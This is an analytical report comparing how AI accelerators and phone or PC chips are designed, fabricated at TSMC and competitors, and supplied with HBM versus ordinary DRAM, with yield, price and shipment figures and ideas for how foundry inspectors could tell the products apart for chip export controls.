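Designers of both kinds of chip start from many of the same inputs. The British company Arm licenses processor designs and its instruction set, the list of basic commands that software can give to a processor. MediaTek uses Arm's ready-made CPU cores in its phone chips, while Apple designs its own cores to run Arm's instruction set. The CPUs that control Google's eighth-generation TPUs are also Arm-based, according to NAND Research, while most Intel and AMD processors for PCs use a different instruction set, x86. Whether a designer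 has an Arm licence is therefore no sign of which kind of chip it is making.

Designers of AI accelerators and consumer chips also depend on the same design software, most of which comes from three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. A government could restrict this software, but the effects would be hard to confine to AI. In May 2025 the US government told the three companies that they needed licences to sell chip-design software to China. The requirement affected Chinese designers of phone chips as well as accelerators, and the government lifted it in early July. Software suppliers could at most help a regulator find out which companies are working on advanced chips. The suppliers would need details of each project to tell what it was for.

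Companies rarely publish what it costs to design a chip, but industry estimates for the most advanced nodes are generally in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Moving an existing range of chips to a new factory costs even more. *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Apple would need $2 billion to $5 billion for redesign and requalification if it left TSMC. Apple can spread such costs over a very large business, with more than 8,000 engineers in 15 design centres.

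If a new chip costs $500 million to design, the design cost per chip is $5 when spread over 100 million phones and $500 when spread over 1 million accelerators. An accelerator is expensive enough to absorb the $500, but a cloud company can save money and time by hiring a partner that already has engineers, tested SerDes blocks and experience with the foundry. Phone-chip companies have all of these because they release new processors every year. Design cost is therefore one reason it is becoming harder to separate the companies that design phone chips from those that design accelerators.

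### Attaching the check to the product

MediaTek's orders in late 2026 show why checking only the company would fail. UDN reports that MediaTek had just launched one phone chip on TSMC's 2-nanometre process, the Dimensity 9600 Pro, and another on the 3-nanometre process, the 9600M. Its accelerator was due to enter mass production in the same quarter. Sources disagree about the accelerator's node. Chiam and colleagues put Google's eighth-generation TPUs on N3, while heise reported that at least their computing dies were on 2 nanometres. Either way, MediaTek had a phone chip on the same process generation, so the company's name and the node together would not show whether an order was for phone chips or accelerators.

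The mask set is a better place for a check. Each die design needs its own masks, so all wafers made with one production set carry the same design. For each set, the foundry could record the designer, the firm placing the order, the planned package and the expected users, and then count the wafers. A MediaTek phone chip and a Google TPU would have separate records even if one company ordered both. Where different products use the same die, as the RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000 do, the record would need to continue after the wafer leaves the foundry.

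The firm's identity still matters because a customer can lie about the product. The United States keeps a list of approved designers for its chip rules. Dies that TSMC had made for another customer were found in a Huawei accelerator. A foundry would want to compare what the customer declares with the layout, the package and what it knows about the customer's business.

Intermediaries could help with that comparison, since they usually know which cloud company or AI developer ordered the finished chips. Broadcom alone could provide this information for six such customers. But more firms are entering the business. DIGITIMES's *Google TPU訂單大搬風 聯發科、Marvell、博通三分天下* (2026) reports that Broadcom has publicly acknowledged that it will not receive all of Google's TPU orders. *Meta, MediaTek, TSMC push AI chips to challenge Google* (Liu, 2026) cites industry sources who say that Meta's partners for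 AI chips include Qualcomm, Broadcom and MediaTek, with Arm also involved. A regulator that wanted to trace custom accelerators through their suppliers would therefore also have to question Qualcomm and MediaTek, the two largest independent designers of phone chips.

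## Comparing fabrication: the same factories, different dies

TSMC can make a phone processor and an AI accelerator in the same factory, on the same machines, in the same week. Their fabrication still differs in die size, process variant and how power reaches the transistors. These differences determine how many chips come from each wafer and explain why phone chips used to move to new processes first. They also give an inspector inside the factory something to look for, though only to a limited extent.

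### One factory, several recipes

Much of TSMC's most advanced production happens at Fab 18 in Tainan, southern Taiwan. Kundojjala and colleagues call it essentially Apple's factory, because the A18 Pro, the A19 Pro and the M3, M4 and M5 all come from its N3 lines. But Fab 18 also makes chips for many other companies, and its customer count rose from 4 in 2020 to 45 in 2025.

The same costly equipment can make different products, and TSMC can reuse much of it for another node. Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026) reports that the company plans to convert N5 capacity to N3. According to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC is also moving work on certain layers to other factories to free space on its N3 lines, so one wafer may pass through more than one factory.

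Each node is a family of related manufacturing processes, and the customer chooses one. In its annual report, TSMC describes N3E and N3P as suitable for both phones and high-performance computing (HPC), N3C as a cheaper version, and N3X as tailored for HPC. The N5 family has a similar high-speed version, N4X. TSMC also counts Apple's tablet and computer chips as HPC, so an order for an HPC process is not necessarily for AI chips. Large customers can also get custom versions. NVIDIA's Blackwell uses one called 4NP, and its successor, Rubin, uses 3NP.

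These versions differ partly in voltage. The energy a circuit uses each time it switches rises with the square of the voltage, so cutting the voltage by 10 per cent saves about 19 per cent of that energy. But transistors that switch quickly at low voltage tend to leak current when idle. This is a serious drawback in a phone, which is idle most of the day, and a smaller one in an accelerator that runs around the clock. Designers can mix fast and low-leakage transistors on one die. Heat limits how high the voltage can go in accelerators too.

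The wiring differs more. A stack of metal layers sits above the transistors, with thin layers at the bottom to join neighbouring circuits and thick ones at the top to carry power and signals across the die. Customers choose how many layers to pay for. At 0.8 volts, a phone die using 5 watts draws about 6 amperes, while an accelerator die using 500 watts draws 625. If the accelerator die is eight times as large, each square millimetre still receives about 12 times as much current. The power lost in a wire is proportional to the square of the current, so accelerator designers need thicker wires, or more of them, which leave less room for the wires that carry signals.

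TSMC's answer is a process called A16 (unrelated to Apple's phone chip of the same name), which moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer and leaves the front for signals. Even this process has much in common with the one for phones, because TSMC builds it on the transistors and design rules of its N2 family.

The next generation of lithography machines, High-NA EUV scanners, may add a further difference. These machines, also made by ASML, can print finer patterns, but Techzine's *TSMC* (2026) puts their price at about $400 million each, twice that of current models. They also expose only half the usual area at a time, about 429 mm². A phone die fits easily within that area, but the manufacturer would have to stitch two exposures together to print an 800 mm² accelerator die. The analyst Dan Hutcheson says this is the main reason TSMC's customers dislike the machines (van Gerven, 2026,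 *TSMC maps dual-track roadmap to 2029 with A12, A13 and N2U*). Larger masks could restore the full area. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that the company plans to start using High-NA machines in 2030 and to work on 12-inch masks in 2031 (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*).

### What die size does to a wafer's output

The earlier example of a twentyfold difference in output between 100 mm² and 800 mm² dies assumed 0.1 flaws per square centimetre. At that density, an 800 mm² die has 0.8 flaws on average.

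The table uses the same formulas as the example, but with the wafer's full 300 mm diameter instead of 294 mm. It adds a die the size of a laptop chip, the RTX 5090's die and a second, higher flaw density, which a new process might have in its early months. Both densities are illustrative.

| Die | Area | Whole dies per wafer | Flawless, at 0.1 flaws per cm² | Flawless, at 0.5 flaws per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
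| Phone | 100 mm² | 640 | 580 | 390 |
| Laptop | 150 mm² | 417 | 360 | 197 |
| RTX 5090 | 750 mm² | 70 | 33 | 1.6 |
| Large accelerator | 800 mm² | 65 | 29 | 1.2 |

The lower defect density is realistic for a mature process. Kundojjala and colleagues put TSMC's N3 yield above 80 per cent for a 150 mm² die, about the size of Apple's basic M-series chips. That yield implies fewer than 0.15 defects per square centimetre.

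The figure of 29 good accelerator dies is too low, though, because makers can switch off faulty parts. The RTX 5090 uses only 170 of the 192 small processors on its die, so up to 22 can be faulty. Flaws in the shared circuits, such as the links between processors, are harder to work around.

Suppose that 60 per cent of an 800 mm² die consists of processors that the maker can switch off, and that the remaining 40 per cent has to be perfect. With enough spare processors, the yield depends only on that 40 per cent:

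*e*^(−0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 73 per cent, or about 47 dies per wafer.

Most of the gain comes from the first spare. If the maker can tolerate only one flaw among the processors, the yield is

*e*^(−0.8) × (1 + 0.48) ≈ 67 per cent, or about 43 dies.

The 0.48 is the average number of flaws in the repeated part of the die. Makers can also sell the same die as several products, putting the best dies in the most expensive product and those with more faulty processors in a cheaper one. Makers of phone and laptop chips can do the same, and Apple has sold M1 chips with seven graphics cores instead of eight. But when 90 per cent of small dies have no flaws, there are far fewer flawed ones to salvage.

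An industry estimate by Chiam and colleagues allows a rough check. They estimate that moving a quarter of TSMC's 2026 smartphone N3 wafers, about 109,000, to accelerators would produce about 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more Ironwood TPUs, which is 6 or 14 per wafer. Rubin has two large computing dies, so 43 usable dies per wafer would make 21 GPUs, well above their figure. They don't explain their calculation, but it may include the other N3 chips in a Rubin system, such as CPUs and network switches. A wafer that could have supplied several hundred phones would therefore supply a few accelerators, or about twenty at best.

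### Why phone chips went first

New processes start with many flaws, and the foundry removes their causes one by one while it makes chips for customers. The last column of the table shows why those customers used to be phone companies. When the flaw density is five times as high, the designer of a phone chip loses about a third of its flawless dies, while the designer of a large accelerator loses nearly all of them.

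Kundojjala and colleagues assume a price of $18,000 per wafer for an advanced Intel process. At that price, a flawless phone die costs about $31 on the mature process and $46 on the new one, while a flawless 800 mm² die costs about $620 and $15,000. With spare processors, a maker that needed only 40 per cent of the large die to be perfect could get about 13 usable dies from each wafer on the new process, at roughly $1,400 each. That is bearable for a chip that sells for thousands of dollars, so die size alone doesn't explain the delay.

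Apple releases new iPhones every autumn, and TSMC knows its orders about three years in advance. Since TSMC's 20-nanometre process of 2014, Apple has taken more than half of each new node's output at launch, and sometimes nearly all of it. Kundojjala and colleagues argue that Apple in effect paid for TSMC to learn how to make each generation well. NVIDIA meanwhile bought wafers made on processes one or two nodes behind, which had become cheaper and more reliable.

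N3 followed this pattern at first. Its original version, N3B, had yield problems and cost too much for the extra density it offered. Its successor, N3E, needed far fewer EUV layers. Phone and PC companies were the main customers during this period. N3 brought in 6 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2023 (TSMC, 2023), 23 per cent in the same quarter of 2025 (TSMC, 2025) and, according to Hardwareluxx, one third in the same quarter of 2026.

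By then, AI accelerators had moved to N3. Google's Ironwood was in production on it in 2025, Amazon's Trainium3 began wafer production in early 2026, and NVIDIA moved from its N5-family process to N3 with Rubin. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, also uses a 3-nanometre process, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 3nm Reportedly to Overtake 5nm as Top Revenue Node in 2H26* (2026).

| TSMC process family | Phone and computer chips | AI accelerators |
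|---|---|---|
| N5, including N4 | Apple M1 and M2; RTX 5090 | Blackwell |
| N3 | Apple A17 to A19 and M3 to M5; Snapdragon 8 Elite; several Dimensity chips; Intel Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake | AMD MI350X; Ironwood; Trainium3; Rubin; Jalapeño |
| N2 | Dimensity 9600 Pro | Computing dies of AMD's MI400 |
| A16 | None confirmed | NVIDIA Feynman (planned) |

Leading phone chips are now moving to N2, which entered volume production at the end of 2025. N2 made up 3 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (TSMC, 2026) and 8 per cent in the third (Market Business News, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). Chiam and colleagues think the shortage of N3 wafers is making phone companies move sooner, because AI customers get priority for them.

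The phone companies have a shorter lead on N2. AMD is adopting it at almost the same time, for the computing dies in its MI400, whose supporting dies use N3. Wei expects N2 capacity to more than double in 2027, and 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026) reports that he named both smartphones and AI as reasons. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate Apple's share of N2 and A16 combined at 48 per cent, which would make N2 the first new node in a decade that Apple does not dominate.

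An inspector can therefore no longer tell much from the node about what a wafer is for. An N3 wafer was very probably for phones or PCs in 2023, but in 2026 it could be for almost any kind of advanced chip.

### How far TSMC's roadmap separates the two

The process node could again help distinguish AI accelerators from consumer chips if TSMC keeps to the two tracks in its April 2026 roadmap. *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes a new process every year for phones and computers and one every two years for AI and high-performance computing. Hutcheson calls this the first such split since the industry began publishing a common roadmap in 1992.

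TSMC's own descriptions are less clear-cut. The table combines the annual report with TSMC's (2026) roadmap announcement, and the A16 date comes from Tom's Hardware.

| Process | Volume production | Uses TSMC names | Power wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | 2027 | HPC | Back of the wafer |
| N2U | 2028 | AI, HPC and mobile | Front |
| A14 | 2028 | HPC, smartphones and AI | Front |
| A13 | 2029 | AI, HPC and mobile | Front |
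| A12 | 2029 | AI and HPC | Back of the wafer |

TSMC intends one track, A16 and A12, for large, hot chips, but it offers the three nodes on the other track to everyone. This may be why journalists disagree about A13, which Tom's Hardware puts on the phone track and Techzine describes as mainly for AI chips. TSMC names both uses, so neither description is quite right.

The shared processes suit phone companies because moving an existing design to a newer version costs little. N2U works with designs for N2P, an earlier variant of the N2 process, and offers 3 to 4 per cent more speed or 8 to 10 per cent less power. A13 shrinks an A14 design by about 3 per cent in each direction, which saves 6 per cent of the area. For a 100 mm² phone die, that adds about 43 dies to every wafer with little or no redesign, a worthwhile gain for a company that sells tens of millions of chips a year.

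A16 offers 8 to 10 per cent more speed than N2P, or 15 to 20 per cent less power, but takes extra design work. IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026) reports that only AI companies need it for now, and that phone, laptop and PC chips will stay on the N2 family before moving to A14. TSMC (2024) announced A16 for production in 2026. Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, has since said that it will be ready that year but that customers' plans put volume production in 2027.

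Reports conflict on whether Apple will use A16. TrendForce, citing a Taiwanese newspaper, lists Apple with NVIDIA among the expected first customers. IT之家 repeats earlier reports that Apple had not begun talks with TSMC about it, and Kundojjala and colleagues expect smartphones to skip it. Phones have less reason to use A16 because they draw too little current to need power wiring on the back of the chip. But Apple also sells large desktop processors, and could use A16 in those and not in iPhones.

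The separation may not last, either. Wei said in October that more customers were helping to develop A14 than had helped with N2 at the same stage, and that he expected A14 to become a larger node. Kundojjala and colleagues expect Apple to take 67 per cent of A14, but IT之家 mentions reports that AMD is considering it for server processors. In 2028 it will therefore be about as hard to tell from the node alone what an A14 wafer is for as it is with an N3 wafer now.

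### Samsung, Intel and SMIC

TSMC's competitors also make both kinds of chip, but their lines and processes differ, so a sign that works at TSMC may fail elsewhere.

Samsung makes its own Exynos phone processors and manufactures chips for other companies. It is to make Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, along with TSMC, and Chiam and colleagues report that it has entered NVIDIA's data-centre supply chain. But its yields have been low. Kundojjala and colleagues put its 3-nanometre yields at 30 to 40 per cent when TSMC's were above 80. They don't give the die size. If the yield was 35 per cent for a 100 mm² phone die, there was about 1 flaw per square centimetre, and fewer than one in 4,000 dies of 800 mm² would have been flawless. Even with the spare processors in the earlier example, only about 3 or 4 per cent would have worked. A foundry can therefore make phone chips, though at a loss, and still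 be unable to make large accelerators in any quantity.

Intel's position is stronger. It makes Panther Lake, a laptop processor, on its 18A process, and Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that a similar die of 150 to 170 mm² would yield 70 per cent or more on the improved version, 18A-P. A 70 per cent yield at 150 mm² corresponds to about 0.24 flaws per square centimetre. At that density, a wafer would hold about 10 flawless dies of 800 mm². Kundojjala and colleagues consider it plausible that Apple will order some of its basic M-series chips from Intel.

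Power wiring on the back of the wafer is one of the better clues to what a chip is for, but it is also less reliable at Intel. At TSMC it will suggest AI or other heavy computing, whereas Intel already uses it in laptop chips, under the name PowerVia.

SMIC, China's largest foundry, has made Huawei's Kirin phone processors and its Ascend accelerators on the same 7-nanometre-class technology. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so SMIC prints the finest layers with several exposures on older machines. Each extra exposure takes time and can misalign the pattern. The resulting flaws do more damage to large Ascend dies than to small Kirin ones, but the lack of EUV machines limits both products. Controls on lithography equipment therefore cannot restrict AI chips without also restricting phone chips. Once the machines are in place, Huawei and SMIC decide how to divide the wafers between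 the two products.

### What an inspector in the factory could see

A foundry's production system already tracks each batch of wafers and controls which masks and recipe the machines use. An inspector with access to this system could check the records for each mask set against the wafers.

Die size is the easiest thing to check, because the inspector only has to measure the distance between the lanes where the saw will cut. A single exposure can print six phone dies of 10 by 10 millimetres, or one large accelerator die.

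The circuits are harder to see on a finished wafer, because the metal layers cover them. An inspector looking for grids of multipliers would need the layout, the masks or images taken before the wiring went on. TSMC inspects its masks with electron beams, so it should have suitable images. Its customers would object to outsiders seeing the images, since a layout contains years of secret work. The foundry could instead calculate a few figures from the layout, such as the die area and the number of matrix units, and let the inspector verify a sample.

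Sampling would work even for fairly small orders. By the earlier calculation, 100,000 accelerators with two dies each take about 4,800 wafers. An order for 100 million phone chips takes about 172,000. If someone hid the accelerator order among the phone chips, it would make up less than 3 per cent of the wafers, which is easy to overlook in a production total. But an inspector who measured about 110 wafers chosen at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one with accelerator dies.

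A large die is not proof of an AI chip, because gaming cards and some network switches and servers use large dies too. AI data centres also buy switches and servers, but not all the chips in them are accelerators. A small die doesn't rule out AI use either, because designers increasingly build accelerators from several dies. An inspector who saw only the N3 wafers for AMD's MI400 would find supporting dies, because the dies that do the matrix arithmetic are on separate N2 wafers. TSMC's A16 process is also an unreliable sign of AI, since TrendForce reports that NVIDIA is considering it for a CPU as well as for its Feynman accelerator.

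When one die serves two markets, as the RTX 5090's does, the wafer doesn't show how each die will be used. Testing the wafer shows which dies work, but the company can decide later which product to sell them as. US rules already require foundries to judge the final use of the chips in some orders. The strongest evidence of a die's final use on the wafer itself is probably the set of HBM controllers along the die's edge. A die built around HBM is of little use without it, so the customer also has to obtain HBM stacks, which come from different factories.

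## Checking the memory: stacked memory and ordinary memory

The companies that make HBM for AI accelerators also make the memory in phones and laptops, and they make both on DRAM wafers. The finished products are easy to tell apart, because an HBM stack has far more connections than ordinary memory and few buyers outside AI. HBM is therefore one of the better signs that a chip is an AI accelerator, although some AI chips don't use it. Because both kinds of memory need the same wafers, demand for AI memory has helped to make phones and PCs more expensive since late 2025.

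### How HBM is built

An HBM maker starts with DRAM dies designed for stacking. It grinds the wafers so thin that a stack of up to 16 dies is less than a millimetre high. Copper-filled holes called through-silicon vias carry data and power through the dies. A base die at the bottom connects the stack to the processor. *DL-PIM* (2025), a paper on memory design, describes three parts of the base die: the interface circuits, a central area for the vias and a section for testing.

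HBM's main advantage is the number of its connections. The first HBM standard, from 2013, gave each stack eight independent channels of 128 bits each, according to slides from The Memory Forum (2014). That makes an interface 1,024 bits wide, and the next four generations kept the same width. HBM4, the newest generation, doubles it to 2,048 bits. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, specifies up to 8 gigabits per second for each bit of that width. The bandwidth of one stack is therefore

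2,048 × 8 gigabits per second ÷ 8 bits per byte = 2,048 GB/s.

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists a top speed of 9.8 gigabits per second per connection for HBM3E, the previous generation. The bandwidth gain in the HBM4 standard therefore comes entirely from the extra width.

Chiam and colleagues report that NVIDIA is also aiming for a higher speed of about 11 gigabits per second per connection, which would give 2,816 GB/s per stack. NVIDIA's Rubin accelerator has eight stacks, so the total would be about 22.5 TB/s, close to the 22 TB/s given in *MemExplorer* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Memory makers find it hard to reach such speeds at acceptable yields, which further limits the supply of HBM4.

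Memory makers used to make the base die of an HBM stack with a DRAM process, but *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) notes that HBM4 uses a logic process, the kind used for processors. This leaves room on the base die for extra circuits, such as the memory controller. SK Hynix chose TSMC to make its HBM4 base dies, so a stack can contain silicon from both a memory maker and a foundry.

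### HBM beside the memory in phones and gaming cards

Phones and thin laptops use LPDDR, a low-power type of DRAM, while gaming cards use GDDR, a fast type made for graphics. The table compares one unit of each. The capacity, bandwidth and power figures are from Wu and colleagues, except HBM4's bandwidth, which is from the standard. Energy is in picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

| | HBM4 stack | LPDDR5X package | GDDR7 chip |
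|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 2,048 bits | 64 bits | 32 bits |
| Speed per connection | 8 Gb/s | 9.6 Gb/s | 32 Gb/s |
| Bandwidth | 2,048 GB/s | 76.8 GB/s | 128 GB/s |
| Capacity | 36 GB | 16 GB | 3 GB |
| Energy to read one bit | About 2.2 pJ | About 5 pJ | About 5.6 pJ |
| Idle power per GB | 50–100 mW | About 8 mW | About 120 mW |
| Position | Inside the processor's package | On top of the processor or near it | On the circuit board around the processor |

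Most of the differences come from where the memory sits. *The Future of Memory* (2025) points out that a circuit board has room for only a limited number of copper traces, and that sending fast signals along them takes a lot of energy. GDDR makes up for its few connections by running each one very fast. HBM has so many connections that it can run each one more slowly, and its short distance to the processor saves energy.

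Space along the edge of the processor die also limits memory bandwidth. It would take 27 LPDDR5X packages to match the bandwidth of one HBM4 stack. By Wu and colleagues' figures, connecting those packages would take up about 110 mm of the die's edge, compared with 15 mm for the HBM4 stack. A die at the reticle limit has a perimeter of 118 mm, and designers usually reserve only two sides for memory. Only two HBM4 stacks fit along a 33 mm side, so using two sides allows four per die. This is one reason Rubin needs two large dies for its eight stacks.

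Phone makers have a good reason to stay with LPDDR. Sixteen gigabytes of HBM would draw 0.8 to 1.6 watts while idle, compared with about 0.12 watts for LPDDR5X. The HBM alone would drain a 15-watt-hour phone battery in 9 to 19 hours. Ma and Patterson call HBM infeasible for mobile devices.

The energy figures for HBM4 are less certain than the widths and speeds. Wu and colleagues measured HBM3E at about 3 picojoules per bit and scaled that down for HBM4. *RPU* (2026) implies about 3.5 for HBM3E, and Ma and Patterson's figures for an HBM4 stack, 40 watts at 1,638 GB/s, give about 3. But *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) gets 6.2 to 6.7 picojoules per bit for HBM4 from a model based on tests of much older HBM2 chips. Reading at Rubin's full 22 TB/s would take about 390 watts on the lowest estimate and nearly 1,200 on the highest. On the highest estimate,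 HBM4 would use more energy per bit than Wu and colleagues' figure for LPDDR5X, so energy use would be a poor way to identify it.

### Who makes it

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the HBM market. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 per cent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 per cent and Micron 18 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research figures in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. The same three companies lead the DRAM market as a whole, with a combined share of about 87 per cent of revenue in the third quarter, according to TrendForce figures in 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*.

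China's largest DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), is trying to become the fourth HBM supplier. A Reuters report from late October 2026, carried by The Standard, says CXMT expected to begin limited production of HBM3E within two months. Unnamed sources put its yields at 20 to 30 per cent, against around 70 per cent at SK Hynix, and one of them said its HBM3E performed more like the older HBM3 in tests. CXMT is pressing ahead because Chinese AI chip companies are short of HBM, partly because of US export controls. Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, are already testing the stacks, and Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* says the two companies could use them in products in 2027.

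When memory is stacked, even a low fault rate per layer can ruin many stacks. Suppose a stack has eight layers and works only if every layer does. A yield of 70 per cent then requires about 96 per cent of layers to succeed, while a yield of 25 per cent requires about 84 per cent. With 12 layers, a maker whose layers succeed 84 per cent of the time would get only one good stack in eight. This is a simplification, because makers test dies before stacking them, but it shows why CXMT can supply a tenth of the world's DRAM by revenue and still struggle with HBM.

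### How much ordinary memory HBM displaces

Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that the ratio could approach four with HBM4. The vias and the wide interface take up space on each die, and a failed stack wastes several dies. Memory makers can't quickly add enough wafers to make up for this, because they first have to build more cleanroom space, the dust-free halls that house the equipment.

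A Rubin accelerator has 288 GB of HBM4. At a ratio of four, the same wafer capacity could have produced

288 GB × 4 = 1,152 GB

of ordinary memory, enough for 96 phones with 12 GB each. At a ratio of three it would be 864 GB, or 72 phones.

That still understates what one accelerator takes from the phone market. Chiam and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Vera, the CPU that works with Rubin, has 1,536 GB of memory, three times as much as its predecessor. Each Vera serves two Rubins, so each accelerator's share is 768 GB, enough for another 64 phones. This memory is LPDDR5X, the type phones use, and JEDEC has been preparing a standard for LPDDR5X modules designed for AI servers.

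HBM also takes up a large share of DRAM wafers across the industry. In a scenario by Chiam and colleagues, a 25 per cent cut in consumer device shipments would free DRAM equal to about 7 per cent of total demand in 2026, measured in bits. That is nearly 80 per cent of HBM demand, so HBM would account for about 9 per cent of all DRAM bits. Each bit of HBM needs three to four times the wafer capacity of a bit of ordinary DRAM, so HBM would use roughly 22 to 28 per cent of the wafers.

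If HBM were limited, memory makers could use the spare wafers to make DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers and PCs, for cloud companies instead of memory for phones. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3E sold for more than four times as much as DDR5, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025). DDR5 prices then rose so fast that, by March 2026, Chiam and colleagues judged DDR5 to be more profitable than HBM. 聯合新聞網 reports that contract prices rose in the third quarter of 2026 mainly because of North American cloud companies' orders for ordinary server memory. AI contributes to that demand, since AI services also run on ordinary servers.

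HBM shortages can also affect accelerator design. NVIDIA is reportedly considering stacks of 8 layers instead of 12 for Rubin Ultra, the successor to Rubin, according to IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*. Each accelerator would have a third less memory, but the same supply of DRAM dies would be enough for 50 per cent more accelerators. Each gigabit would cost an estimated 10 to 20 per cent more, because the cost of the base die would be spread over fewer DRAM dies.

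### What happened to prices

Contract prices for conventional DRAM (all types except HBM) rose 45 to 50 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). In October, TrendForce had forecast a rise of only 18 to 23 per cent. It then forecast a further rise of 90 to 95 per cent for the first quarter of 2026. IT之家 gives DRAM contract price rises of about 80 per cent for the second quarter and 40 per cent for the third.

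If the first-quarter forecast was right, second-quarter prices were about 5.1 times those of the third quarter of 2025 (1.475 × 1.925 × 1.8). That fits the research firm Gartner's statement, in Free Press Journal's *Global PC Shipments Fall 22.4% To 55.4 Million In Q3 2026*, that DRAM costs had risen fivefold in a year. The size of the third-quarter rise is less clear. IDC, another research firm, describes it as a low double-digit percentage in IT-Online's *Smartphone shipments tank, with worse to come* (2026), well below IT之家's figure.

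Memory makers benefited greatly from this. Industry-wide DRAM revenue rose from $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $192.6 billion a year later. Micron closed its consumer brand, Crucial, in late 2025 to focus on data centres.

Device makers passed on part of the cost. Apple raised iPhone Pro prices by $100 with the iPhone 18 Pro, and Samsung raised prices for phones already on sale, according to Tom's Guide's *Global smartphone shipments plunge a record 22%*. People who build their own PCs paid retail prices directly, with 128 GB of DDR5 selling for as much as $3,399, according to Tom's Hardware's *PC shipments tumble over 20% in 3Q26 as chip shortages bite*.

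### What happened to shipments

PC shipments rose at first because companies bought early to avoid the coming price increases, and because the end of support for Windows 10 led people to replace old computers. The table gives IDC's preliminary figures, as reported in Ubrani and Bouchard's *2025 Holiday PC Shipments Exceed Expectations as Vendors Accelerate Inventory Purchases* (2026), Bouchard and Ngatia's *PC Market Enters Volatile Year with Confidence* (2026), IT-Online's *PC shipments tank as memory crunch bites* (2026) and Lilly's *PC Shipments Plunge 20% Amid Warning The Worst Is Yet To Come* (2026).

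| Quarter | PCs shipped | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 76.4 million | Up 9.6% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 65.6 million | Up 2.5% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 68.2 million | Down 4.9% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 62.7 million | Down 20.1% |

Gartner measured a similar fall in the third quarter, 22.4 per cent, though it counted only 55.4 million PCs. IDC attributes the fall to sellers having stocked up earlier in the year, while Gartner blames higher prices and scarce components, not excess stock. Either way, memory is behind much of the fall, since sellers stocked up because they expected prices to rise.

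Smartphone shipments fell by about as much. IDC counted 255.3 million in the third quarter of 2026, down 22 per cent from a year earlier and the largest fall it has recorded. Counterpoint estimated a 20 per cent fall, which made it the weakest third quarter since 2012, according to The Indian Express' *Global smartphone shipments record worst third quarter in 14 years*. Memory was not the only cause. Apple reduced its shipments by moving the basic iPhone 18 out of the autumn launch.

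The differences between brands suggest that memory prices were nonetheless the main cause. Memory makes up a larger share of the cost of a cheap phone, and people who buy cheap phones are more sensitive to price. Samsung's shipments fell 5.8 per cent and Apple's 4 per cent, while those of Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo, which sell many cheaper phones, fell between 29 and 35 per cent. Samsung and Apple together accounted for only 6 million of the 72 million fall in phone shipments.

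These falls are measured, though the figures are preliminary. The forecasts have a mixed record. In December 2025, IDC expected smartphone shipments to fall 0.9 per cent in 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *Component shortage, product delays to dent smartphone industry growth in 2026*, which now looks far too optimistic. Its forecast for PCs, a fall of 5 to 9 per cent according to NDTV Profit's *AI Vs PCs*, has been more accurate so far, as IDC's quarterly figures imply a fall of about 8 per cent over the first nine months of 2026. The full-year fall will exceed the forecast if fourth-quarter shipments are down more than about 12 per cent from a year earlier.

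Forecasters also disagree about when the shortage will end. IDC expects no recovery in phones before 2028. TrendForce expects conventional DRAM prices to rise another 10 to 15 per cent in the last quarter of 2026 and says that PC makers may get less memory in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%*. Acer's chief executive, Jason Chen, told reporters that the memory makers were exaggerating the shortage to protect their margins. He expects PC prices to fall in late 2027 as new Chinese factories start production. But if CXMT uses much of its new capacity for HBM, less will be left for PCs. At a yield of 25 per cent, CXMT would need nearly three times as many DRAM dies as SK Hynix for each good stack.

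### How well HBM identifies an AI chip

HBM is a reliable sign of the largest AI accelerators. Epoch AI says manufacturers produce it almost exclusively for AI, and four US designers of AI chips bought nearly all of it in late 2025. NVIDIA's Blackwell and Rubin, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's Instinct chips all use it.

HBM is also easy to recognise before it is stacked. Its DRAM dies are made with their own masks, which leave space for the vias, so an inspector at a memory factory could tell them from phone memory. HBM sales records would also provide a check on the foundry's records. Making 100,000 Rubins takes 800,000 HBM stacks, most of which would have to come from three companies. A customer who told the foundry that its large dies were for gaming cards would have trouble explaining such a purchase.

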